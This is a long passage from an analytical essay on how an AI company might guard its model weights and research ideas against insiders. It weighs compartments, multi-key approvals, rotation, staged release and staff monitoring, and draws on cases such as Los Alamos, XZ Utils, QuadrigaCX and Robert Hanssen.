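Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model straight away. A stolen technique is useful only to a thief with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but that thief can use it in every later model. RAND cites an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a company that learned eight months' worth of a rival's techniques could match the rival's results with half the computing power it would otherwise have needed. This advantage is temporary because others may discover the same techniques. A company therefore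 has to protect some ideas for years but some only for weeks.

RAND sets out five security levels for such ideas, each matched to a more capable attacker. Compartments become stricter from the second level upwards.

| Level | Typical measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and common industry practice | Small |
| 3 | Formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, divided networks, checks on suppliers | Larger, but achievable for an ordinary company |
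| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded premises, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the organisation operates, and may need government help |

These levels are based on a literature search and the judgement of 20 experts, and nobody has tested whether a company at level 4 would keep its secrets from the attackers that level is meant to stop. The experts thought that attacks through people were highly feasible for all five kinds of attacker, including the weakest. RAND takes no position on which ideas deserve the upper levels, but it expects security at those levels to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights, because restricting access to a file affects far fewer people than controlling what researchers may say to one another.

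### Los Alamos and the rest of the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme in the Second World War tried both approaches at once. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know everything needed for his own job and nothing else. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where tens of thousands of people worked on enriching uranium, most did not know what the work was for.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, persuaded Groves to accept looser rules within the laboratory. Scientists with full clearance could discuss one another's work and attend a regular colloquium on the laboratory's main problems. In exchange, the army limited their contact with outsiders by housing them behind a fence, censoring their mail and restricting their travel.

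The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later described two cases in which secrecy had done harm. In one, workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have set off a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody had told them enough about the material for them to know that water made this more likely. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger, and the laboratory then insisted on explaining the physics to the plant's staff.

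The other case involved young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant. They took nine months to solve three problems. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they solved nine problems in three months, nine times the rate. Feynman said they had begun inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. He was recalling this about thirty years later, and the group would have improved somewhat with practice, so the ninefold figure doesn't precisely measure the effect of secrecy. Still, the soldiers could hardly have improved the method without knowing its purpose.

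There were also spies under the freer arrangement. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, attended discussions throughout the laboratory, as did Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he volunteered to help Soviet intelligence. Stricter compartments would have limited what each of them heard. They would have done less to prevent Fuchs's most damaging disclosure, because his own job was to work on implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb. He also passed on information about uranium enrichment, which he had worked on earlier in Britain and New York. His successive jobs gave him access to several compartments, so he could combine information from them without attending a colloquium.

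Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet programme, and nobody knows how much longer the bomb would have taken under Groves's rule. Los Alamos supports either choice for a company deciding how freely its researchers may talk, because the laboratory solved a very hard problem in just over two years but spies passed the solution to its main rival.

### Missed connections

The 100 projects in the earlier example form 4,950 pairs. With no compartments, anyone might notice that two projects conflict, duplicate each other or together reveal a danger. If the projects are split evenly into ten separate compartments, only 450 pairs have both projects in the same compartment, and nobody can see both projects in any of the other 91%. If each compartment needs the same tool, which takes two weeks to build, the company may spend twenty weeks building it ten times.

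Restricting who can see information can lead governments to miss warnings of serious harm. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, reported that the Central Intelligence Agency learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, held an American visa. In March it learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not add the two men to its watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped to hijack an aircraft. When an FBI criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search for Mihdhar, a colleague told him that the rules on intelligence material prevented it. The Commission concluded that everyone involved had been confused about those rules.

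That confusion matters when designing compartments because officials who were unsure of the rules kept quiet, even when they were allowed to share. They could be punished for sharing too much but faced no comparable risk for sharing too little. The Commission blamed excessive secrecy between agencies and recommended incentives for sharing, though it did not claim to know that better sharing would have stopped the attacks.

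After blaming a disaster partly on too little access to information, the US government shared information more widely. In 2010, less than a decade after the disaster, that wider access allowed Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst in Iraq, to copy and leak more than 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the State Department had opened to the military. The department soon cut the connection.

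A company can recover most of the lost connections without giving everyone access to everything. Ten compartments form 45 pairs. If 45 of the 100 employees each belong to a different pair of compartments, then for each of the 4,950 pairs of projects, at least one person can see both. The expected loss rises from 9.6 projects to about 13.6, and no single person can disclose more than 20. One coordinator with access to everything could make the same connections with a lower expected loss of 10.4 projects, but could disclose all 100 and would be an obvious target. The 45 also have a better chance than the coordinator of understanding what they see, since each follows only two compartments. They still need permission to talk about it, which the FBI investigator's colleague thought she did not have.

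### Wrongdoing behind the walls

Secrecy also keeps information from colleagues who would object. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain communications without warrants, and the White House strictly controlled who could know about it. At first, John Yoo was the only lawyer told about the programme in the Justice Department office that advises on the legality of presidential actions, and even the head of that office did not know. In a joint report published by the inspectors general of five agencies in 2009, the Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer extraordinary and inappropriate. He found that the lack of review had contributed to a factually flawed legal analysis.

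Yoo left in 2003, and the lawyers who took over his work soon found serious problems. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of the programme as lawful, and several senior officials prepared to resign. Bush then changed the programme. For more than two years, this doubtful programme had needed only one lawyer from Yoo's office to stay legally approved, and adding a handful of people who knew the law was enough to force a change.

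Some of Snowden's disclosures raise the same difficulty. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which he had exposed, went beyond what Congress had authorised. Tighter limits on administrators would have made it harder for him to copy documents about foreign intelligence that had no bearing on Americans' privacy, but also harder for the public to learn about the telephone records.

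In an AI company, a small team could use a tent to hide a dangerous test result as easily as to protect a valuable technique. The people most likely to object may be safety researchers in another compartment. To deal with this, a company can let reviewers who do not report to the project's leaders see inside every compartment. In the example of 100 projects, adding two reviewers who cover five compartments each would raise the expected loss from 9.6 projects to 10.5. Each reviewer could disclose 50 projects, so the company would have to choose and protect them carefully. Assigning two reviewers to every compartment would make it harder to bribe one of them or talk one into silence, but it would slightly increase the expected loss.

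## Keeping spare people and the means to undo a decision

A company that assigns two reviewers to every compartment can let either one clear a project alone or require both to agree. Both arrangements are called redundancy, but they have opposite effects. If either reviewer can act alone, work continues when one is ill, but an outsider has more people to target. Requiring both to agree prevents a bribed reviewer from clearing a project without the other, but it also creates more ways for work to stall.

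*On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) describes the same conflict in backing up a cryptographic key. An owner who puts a full copy in each of several safe deposit boxes can recover the key as long as one copy survives, but a thief needs to open only one box. The owner can instead split the key so that recovery needs every piece. Suppose the key is the digit 7 and there are three boxes. The owner puts two random digits, say 4 and 8, in two of the boxes. 7, 4 and 8 add up to 19, so the owner puts the last digit of that sum, 9, in the third box. Subtracting 4 and 8 from 9, going from 0 back to 9 where necessary, gives 7. A thief with only two of the pieces learns nothing about the key. But if any piece is lost, the owner can't recover the key from the others. Karnin and colleagues called this danger the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats punch cards.

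### How often a rule blocks a legitimate action

Suppose each of the five key holders has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the company needs to act, because they are asleep, ill or on an aircraft, and that their absences are independent. If the action needs k keys, absence blocks it when at least 6 − k holders are unreachable. The chance of that is

P(blocked) = Σ C(5, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5−j), summed over j from 6 − k to 5.

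The last column repeats the earlier figures for abuse, in which each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised.

| Keys needed | Chance that absence blocks a legitimate action | Chance that compromised holders can act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.046% | 0.38% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.0078% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 1 in 310 million |

To choose a threshold, a designer has to compare the harm from a wrongful action with the harm from blocking a legitimate one. Going from two keys to three raises the chance of a block by 0.81 percentage points and lowers the chance of abuse by 0.38, which is worthwhile if a wrongful action would do more than about twice as much harm as a block. Going from three keys to four raises the chance of a block by 7.3 points and lowers the chance of abuse by less than 0.01, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful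 action would do more than about 950 times as much harm. Three keys are best when a wrongful action would do between about 2 and 950 times as much harm as a block.

This assumes the company needs the action once in the period the 2% covers. If it needs the action ten times, it has ten chances of being blocked, and both break-even points rise tenfold.

The company can also change the number of key holders. With seven holders and a threshold of three, the chance of a block falls to 0.018%, but the chance of abuse rises to 0.026%. With seven holders and a threshold of four, the chances are 0.27% and 0.0005% respectively, both lower than with three of five. The improvement depends on finding two more people who are competent, trustworthy and independent of the others. A shared cause can make several holders dishonest at once, and it can also make them unreachable, as when four of the seven fly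 to the same conference.

A company can often retry a blocked action once the people it needs are awake, but it may never recover a lost key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key to the results. All three parts were needed, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the society had to annul the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Heise online's *WTF* reported that the society had to repeat a month of voting for seven posts and relaxed the rule to require only two of the three parts.

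If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the new rule cuts the chance of another unreadable election from 5.9% to 0.12%. If each also has a 2% chance of being corrupt, it raises the chance of successful collusion from 0.0008% to 0.12%. The society accepted a higher risk of fraud to make a repeat of the failed election less likely.

### When only one person knows the work

It is harder for a company to tell how many people understand a system than to count its keys. Software developers use the "truck factor", the number of people who would have to quit or be hit by a truck before a project was in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimates it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code.

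One way to estimate a software project's truck factor starts by scoring developers on each file, based on whether they created it, how often they changed it and how often others did. Developers with high scores are counted as able to maintain the file. The developer responsible for the most files is then removed from the calculation, followed by the next, until more than half of the files have nobody left who could maintain them. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

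The truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project, was one for 34% of the projects studied and two for another 31%. For the core of the Linux operating system, it was 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 when its thousands of contributed installation recipes were included and two when they were left out.

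Avelino and colleagues also asked the developers whether losing these people would put the project in trouble. Developers from 30 of the 62 projects agreed at least partly, while those from 27 disagreed, mostly because someone else could take over. Two projects had lost their only main author and carried on. A third project had become almost inactive.

More recent work leaves the size of the problem unclear. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) gives a project a score of one if a single author made 80% of the recorded changes. Some projects score much higher, such as the graphics library gdk-pixbuf with 212, but these scores can't be compared with the 2016 figures because the measure is defined differently. *Myth* (2024), which questions whether losing core developers is critical, cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped for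 a year or more. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. A 10% chance of being unreachable may therefore be too low for volunteers. Projects also fail for other reasons. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) cites a survey of 104 failed projects, which found that the most common causes were a strong competitor, obsolescence, and owners who lacked time or interest.

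The truck factor counts the people whose absence would stop the work. It differs from the size of the smallest group able to commit sabotage, which could be one person if ten others might each be able to publish a harmful version. A company should raise the truck factor without letting more people act alone. Documentation does this because it passes on knowledge without permissions, and Avelino and colleagues' respondents recommended it far more often than anything else. The hypothetical company could train two understudies to run its storage system on test data but give them no access to the model weights. If an engineer leaves, two managers acting together could switch on an understudy's access. The written instructions would also help an intruder, so the company has to protect them too.

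### QuadrigaCX

The Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX at first looked like an extreme case of dependence on one person. In January 2019 it announced that its chief executive and co-founder, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the month before. The exchange closed within weeks. According to Investment Executive, many people believed that the clients' assets still existed but that nobody could reach them, because only Cotten had the login credentials.

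Ontario Securities Commission staff reached a different conclusion in *QuadrigaCX*, a review whose findings no tribunal or court has tested. They found that clients had lost at least C$169 million, mostly through fraud by Cotten, who had controlled the company alone from 2016. About C$115 million of the losses came from his trading with clients through accounts he had opened under false names and credited with money that did not exist. He lost another C$28 million of clients' assets on other exchanges and spent millions on his lifestyle.

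Cotten's sole control of QuadrigaCX exposed the company to both his absence and his dishonesty. A spare set of keys would have helped only with his absence, and by the time he died almost no assets were left to recover. A required second signature could have stopped him from moving assets to other exchanges, but not from inventing balances in the company's own records, which involved no transfer. To detect the invented balances, someone independent would have had to compare what the company owed its clients with what it held.

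### XZ Utils

An outsider can also exploit an organisation's search for a spare person. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin maintained it alone and unpaid for years. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes what followed. From April 2022, people using other names complained about the slow pace. In June one wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that the work was an unpaid hobby. Another person then sympathised with him about his health and urged him to hand over part of the work. About a week later, Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By the end of 2022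 Tan could change the program directly, and in February 2024 used that access to hide a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's computers.

LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the complaining accounts were widely thought to be fakes created to push Collin into accepting help. Nobody has publicly established who was behind them, though LWN considers state support plausible.

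Either of two people could now publish a new version alone. This made the project less dependent on Collin, but one person could still sabotage it, as Tan did. A rule that both maintainers approve each release would have forced Tan to get the backdoor past Collin. That might not have been very hard, since Collin was short of time and Tan had hidden the code in files that reviewers rarely read closely.

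The complaints were effective because of Collin's workload, and Tan was the helper available. LWN cautions that paid maintainers with plenty of time also welcome outside help, so a salary alone would not have prevented this. An organisation is safer if it finds a deputy before it urgently needs one. It can also let a helper do most of the work for years without giving them the power to publish it. If strangers are pressing for someone's promotion, the organisation should find out who those strangers are before it decides.

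### Rotation and compulsory leave

Spare people also let an organisation move staff between posts, which breaks up relationships that an outsider has spent time building. In 1998, Germany's federal government issued a directive on rotating staff in sensitive posts, and some customs services move officials between offices at regular intervals, according to the anti-corruption centre U4.

Klaus Abbink designed his bribery experiment, mentioned earlier in connection with random pairing, to test this policy. Abbink (1999) describes it in *Staff Rotation*, the working paper behind the 2004 article. In each of 30 rounds, a player in the role of a firm could offer an official up to 9 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who then favoured the firm gave up 6 units, earned the firm 20 and cost 16 other participants 3 each. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players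 would be disqualified and lose all their earnings.

Abbink compared 18 pairs who stayed together, taken from an earlier experiment, with 54 people whom the computer paired afresh at random each round.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (units) | 2.93 | 1.65 | −44% |
| Rounds in which the official favoured the firm | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |

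Officials in the changing pairs were also less likely to return the favour after an offer, presumably because the firm could not reward them in the next round. Later experiments found similar effects on officials but mixed effects on the firms offering bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to repaying bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries repaid bribes less often when they met strangers, and that German participants playing firms also offered bribes less often.

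These games model a briber who needs repeated favours, but someone who wants a copy of a file needs only one favour. Abbink pointed out that bribery had influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though the parties had no further dealings. Real organisations also rotate staff more slowly than the games, which change partners every round, and a patient recruiter can keep in touch with someone who has changed jobs.

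Abbink listed the drawbacks of rotation, including training, unfamiliarity with the work and higher pay for people who can do several jobs, but the experiment did not measure them. If a post takes six months to learn, people who move every two years spend a quarter of their time as beginners, and those who move every five years spend a tenth. Beginners are easier to deceive because they do not yet know what a normal request looks like. Rotation also spreads secrets, but it leaves the company with several people who can do each job.

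Compulsory leave is a shorter form of rotation. American bank supervisors have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts spend at least two consecutive weeks away each year. Many frauds need constant upkeep, such as new false entries to cover earlier losses, and a stand-in may notice when that upkeep stops. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only a few days off in the previous year. Leave does little to reveal a quick, one-off theft. For the rule to work, the absent person must have no remote access, and somebody else must do the job. The company also learns whether it can manage without that person.

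### Delay, staged release and rollback

Some wrong decisions will get past every approver, so a company also needs ways to survive them. One is a waiting period between approving an action and carrying it out. If there is a 20% chance each day that someone notices a bad change and cancels it, a week's wait gives a 79% chance of catching it, but the wait achieves nothing if nobody checks. At Bybit, a day's delay would have given staff time to examine the transfer without relying on the altered web page, but they would have needed a reason to do so.

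In a staged release, a change reaches a few users first. Suppose a service has a million users and releases each change to 10,000 of them, then to 100,000, then to everyone. If staff have a 50% chance of detecting a harmful change at each of the two early stages, it will reach 280,000 users on average instead of a million. If the chance is 80%, the average falls to 64,000.

Linux distributions, which package programs such as XZ Utils for users, also release software in stages. Tan pressed them to adopt the new version quickly, but it had reached only test editions and one continuously updated distribution when a developer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor in March 2024. Nobody seems to have exploited it by then. LWN attributes the discovery partly to luck and partly to a community in which people can investigate odd behaviour. Staging allowed time for the discovery but could not guarantee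 it, because a problem without symptoms can pass through every stage, and the backdoor was designed to show none until its owner used it. Staging also does little to protect an attacker's chosen victim who is among the first users.

Debian, one of the distributions, withdrew the harmful version on the day Freund reported it. It later shut down the computers that build its software and set them up again in case the malicious code had spread to them. The earlier version it rolled back to also dated from after Tan had begun publishing releases. When an organisation discovers that a trusted person was working for someone else, it may have to check years of earlier work before it knows which version is safe.

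An organisation also needs to keep its means of recovery out of reach of whoever causes the damage. In 2014 Code Spaces, a company that stored software for other businesses, closed after an intruder got into its cloud account and deleted most of its data and backups. An administrator with the same access could have done the same. A company can keep one backup under a different person's control and practise restoring it, since an untested backup may not work.

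### Harms that nobody can undo

Even a good rollback restores only part of what was lost.

| Harm | What the company can restore | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A bad change to a model's instructions | The earlier instructions | Anything users did because of the model's answers |
| A wrongful bank payment | Sometimes the money, if the bank acts quickly | Money that the thief has already moved on |
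| Deletion of files | Whatever is in a separate backup | Work done since that backup |
| Theft of a password | Security, by changing the password | Files that the thief has already read |
| Disclosure of a secret technique, or theft of model weights | Nothing that stops the thief from using them | The secrecy itself |

No later decision can reverse injury, death or disclosure. To prevent these harms, a company has to rely on limiting access, requiring several approvals and waiting before it acts. One approver may be enough for changes that the company can detect and reverse within an hour.

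A waiting period suits an action that the company can safely delay, such as releasing a new model. It is dangerous for an action that prevents harm, such as closing a security hole that thieves are already using, because the losses during the wait may be permanent.

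## Watching staff, and what it costs

A waiting period helps only if someone uses it to look for trouble, and most other safeguards also depend on people who read logs, answer alarms or ask a colleague why she needs a file. Watching staff works differently from limiting what they can do. If the hypothetical company's storage system won't copy the model weights unless two engineers agree, no engineer can copy them alone. With only an alarm, an engineer could still start copying, though the alarm may bring someone in time to stop her, and knowing about it may deter her from trying.

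Deterrence depends on what she wants. Suppose an engineer cares only about money, a buyer offers her G for the weights, and getting caught would lose her the payment and cost her L in earnings and freedom. The theft is a bad bargain if her chance of getting caught is higher than

G / (G + L).

If an engineer values her career and liberty at $5 million, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to make her refuse $500,000 for a secret. To make her refuse $50 million, the chance would have to exceed 91%. So deterrence weakens as the secret becomes more valuable. It has no effect on someone who has been deceived into thinking she is doing nothing wrong, and little on a sincere convert who is willing to go to prison. But a deceived engineer doesn't hide her actions, so an alarm may still reveal them in time to stop her.

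### Whether limits can replace surveillance

The case for relying on limits and watching people less has five steps:

1. A company watches its staff mainly to catch harmful acts that one person could carry out.
2. If a system refuses an act without a second person's consent, one person cannot carry it out.
3. Watching each person for signs of that act then adds little protection.
4. Watching has a cost for everyone watched, and nearly all of them are innocent.
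5. A company that strengthens its limits can therefore watch its staff less, and should.

Watching staff adds little while a limit works, but limits can fail. An administrator may switch off the approval check, two engineers may collude, or a reviewer may approve everything out of habit. At the National Security Agency, as described earlier, staff left server racks unlocked despite the new two-person controls, and inspectors had to visit to find out. A company needs logs, and people who read them, to tell whether a limit is working.

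Both sides can be right if they mean different kinds of watching. Suppose each of the six storage engineers opens the weight-storage system on four days a year. A reviewer checking the limit would have 24 sessions a year to examine, and could ask about every one. If the company had no limit and instead searched its forty employees' messages for signs of a disloyal engineer, it would have about 460,000 messages a year to search, assuming each employee sends 50 per working day. A strong limit lets the company examine a few systems closely and leave most conversations alone. It reduces the need for monitoring least when protecting research ideas, because a researcher can share those in conversation without using any system.

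### How many innocent people an accurate alarm flags

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, one of whom is malicious. It installs an alarm that is 99% accurate, in the sense that it flags 99% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Of the 1,999 innocent staff, it flags about 20. The investigators receive a list of about 21 names, and the chance that any given person on it is malicious is

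0.99 / (0.99 + 19.99) ≈ 4.7%.

An employee flagged by a 99% accurate alarm is much less than 99% likely to be malicious, because malicious employees are so rare. The chance is lower still if the company might not have a malicious employee at all. If only one company in ten of this size has one, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

The company can adjust the alarm or add another.

| Arrangement | Innocent people flagged | Chance of flagging the malicious person | Chance that a flagged person is malicious |
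|---|---|---|---|
| The 99% accurate alarm | 20 | 99% | 4.7% |
| A cautious setting that wrongly flags 0.1% | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Two independent 99% alarms that must agree | 0.2 | 98% | 83% |

The 50% in the cautious setting is an assumption, but reducing false alarms usually reduces detection too. Two alarms work very well in the table because their mistakes are independent. If both respond to night work, they will wrongly flag the same new parents and engineers in other time zones.

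If the alarm runs every week and its errors are independent from week to week, it will wrongly flag about 41% of innocent staff, or roughly 810 people, at least once a year. It will raise about 1,040 false alarms a year in total, and checking them at four hours each would occupy more than two full-time investigators. Investigators who have already cleared several hundred colleagues may well clear the next one without checking carefully.

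In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council made a similar calculation for the polygraph, or lie detector. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. Lowering the sensitivity so that only about 40 innocent employees failed would let eight of the spies pass.

Limiting access reduces this problem. If only 20 of the 2,000 staff can reach the model weights, an alarm that covers only those 20 will wrongly flag one person about every five weeks. If the malicious employee is one of the 20, the chance that a flagged person is malicious rises to 84%.

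### Where monitoring worked

Some of the best evidence on monitoring comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), which studied 392 American restaurants in five chains that adopted software to detect theft by waiters. A waiter can, for example, pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale in the computer. The software searched sales records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report on the staff responsible. Its maker installed it restaurant by restaurant, on a schedule that seems unrelated to how much theft each one suffered, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it.

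Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The weekly reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by much more, about $2,975 a week, or 7%. The software reported only thefts too blatant to explain away, so some of the extra revenue may be hidden theft that stopped. Waiters may also have worked harder to sell drinks and please customers, to make up in tips what they had lost from stealing. Average tips rose slightly, which fits that explanation. Known thieves were more likely to leave than other staff, apparently by choice, but most of the improvement came from people who stayed and changed their behaviour.

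*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building began, Olken chose some villages at random and told them they would certainly be audited. The auditors then read out their findings at a public meeting. To measure theft independently of the audits, engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, surveyed local prices and wages, and compared the likely cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

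On average, 24% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain lowered the missing share by about eight percentage points, but audited villages were still missing nearly 20%. Most of the auditors' findings concerned faulty procedures and could not have proved a crime. Project officials in audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one kind of favour with another.

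### Where monitoring backfired

In an experiment Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, control made people less generous. An agent held 120 units of money and chose how many to give up for a principal, who received double that amount. The principal could leave the choice free or force the agent to give at least 10. Agents gave about 23 units on average when left free and about 17 when the principal imposed the minimum. Many agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Principals did receive more by imposing a minimum of 20, because it added more in forced giving than it lost in voluntary giving.

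Nobody in this experiment was under surveillance, though people usually treat it as a warning about surveillance. The minimum removed some of the agent's options, so staff may resent a two-person rule as well as a camera. Later experimenters replicated the result and found that the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both players, which is a reason to apply approval rules to executives as well as engineers.

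In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. Because this might only show that employers monitor staff who misbehave, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those told they were under surveillance cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker among participants whom the researchers had treated respectfully and paid as promised.

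*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, combined earlier studies and found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance, and that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive. The final version, which covered 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and some evidence that it raises stress. An average can hide differences, however. *The Invisible Eye?*, a pair of field studies, found that call quality was better when employees were assessed at shorter intervals.

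The studies differ partly because they measured different things. The restaurant software looked for one kind of theft, identified the waiter and informed a manager who could act. In Indonesia, a dishonest official faced embarrassment in front of the whole village. Participants in the cheating experiment knew someone was watching but had less reason to expect a penalty. Thiel and colleagues similarly distinguish cases where monitoring leads to an immediate response to a specific offence from cases where an employer also relies on conscience. Performance is also separate from theft, because an employee who works no faster under surveillance may still steal less.

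None of these experiments involved a rare act with enormous consequences. If monitoring reduced each storage engineer's chance of helping an outsider by 22%, from 10% to 7.8%, the chance that at least one of the six would help would fall from 47% to 39%. Requiring two of them to agree would lower the risk from 47% to 11% without any monitoring, and to 7% with it. A 22% reduction may be valuable to a restaurant manager, but here monitoring adds only modestly to a limit such as the two-person requirement and is a poor substitute for it.

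### Robert Hanssen

People who watch their colleagues have unusual access, which makes them key people themselves. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. From 1979 until his arrest in 2001, with long breaks, he sold secrets to Soviet and then Russian intelligence. He exposed dozens of people secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) that he had avoided being caught because the FBI's internal security was so weak, not because he was a master spy.

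Hanssen used the FBI's computer system to find out whether anyone suspected him. He searched it for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation. An alarm for that combination of searches would have avoided most of the false positives in the earlier example, because very few innocent agents would trigger it.

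In 1999 Hanssen came across documents on the FBI's shared system about its hunt for a spy. Investigators had meant to keep them off the system, but staff had uploaded many by mistake. The spy was Hanssen himself, though the investigators were pursuing a CIA officer. Hanssen learned the man's name within a day and decided to warn the Russians about the investigation.

The FBI had evidence that the spy might be one of its own employees, but it opened no inquiry into any of them until late 2000. It sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented the CIA officer as a spy, although several senior managers doubted that he was one. The FBI later cleared him. Investigators may be slow to suspect colleagues in their own organisation, or in their own part of it.

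Limits depend on monitoring, but monitoring also depends on the records that good limits produce, and the investigators lacked these. In 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviet authorities had arrested its two most valuable Soviet sources. A task force tried to list the employees who had known about them but could not, because document controls were so poor, and it investigated nobody.

Other checks failed for simpler reasons. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the report, and no rule required him to pass it on. The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test. After the arrest of the CIA spy Aldrich Ames in 1994, the FBI's leaders rejected random tests, largely because of false positives. That was a reasonable worry, but they adopted no alternative. Hanssen said later that a serious requirement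 to disclose his finances would have deterred him most. He had paid some of the Russians' cash into an account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

A company should count its insider-risk investigators when it works out its smallest sufficient groups. If an investigator can read colleagues' messages and close a case alone, an outsider who wins her over gains a list of possible recruits and a way to protect them. The company can require two investigators to close a case, log every search investigators make, and have a separate team review the logs. Allegations about investigators need to go to someone outside their department. Two years after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI still relied on agents to check who had opened the files on their own cases. An independent auditor would have been less likely to miss a colleague's misconduct.

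### Vetting and nationality

Hanssen's background gave little warning. He had been a police officer and an accountant, went to Mass every day and held strongly anti-Communist views. Investigators rechecked his background only once, 20 years after he joined. They relied mainly on interviews with people he had named, and did not interview him.

Individual checks are weak, but dismissing staff by nationality instead would remove many innocent people and leave much of the risk. Suppose 200 of 2,000 staff come from a country whose intelligence service is trying to steal the company's secrets, and each of them is ten times as likely as a colleague to be compromised, 1% against 0.1%. On average, there would be 2 compromised people among the 200 and 1.8 among the other 1,800. If the company dismissed the whole group, it would lose 198 innocent people and still employ almost half of the compromised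 ones. The foreign service could also try to recruit from the 1,800, and one of them might volunteer, as Hanssen, the son of a Chicago police lieutenant, did to the Soviets.

Suspicion based on origin can also damage an investigation. In 1999 American prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets after an espionage inquiry focused on him. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had held him. The laboratory's former head of counterintelligence said that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. The official who led the early inquiry denied this.

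American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and usually by citizenship too, unless a law or government contract requires it. But export rules may require a company to get a licence before it shows certain technology to some foreign nationals. Setting checks by role rather than nationality is fairer and probably more effective. Everyone with access to the model weights would answer the same questions about debts, outside employment and contact with foreign officials.

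A foreign government can put pressure on an engineer by threatening her relatives abroad. She is also the person most likely to know about such an approach, but she has less reason to report it if she expects her employer to treat her as a suspect. The company can promise that she won't lose her job if she reports an approach promptly, and agree in advance what help it will give her.

### Whistleblowers

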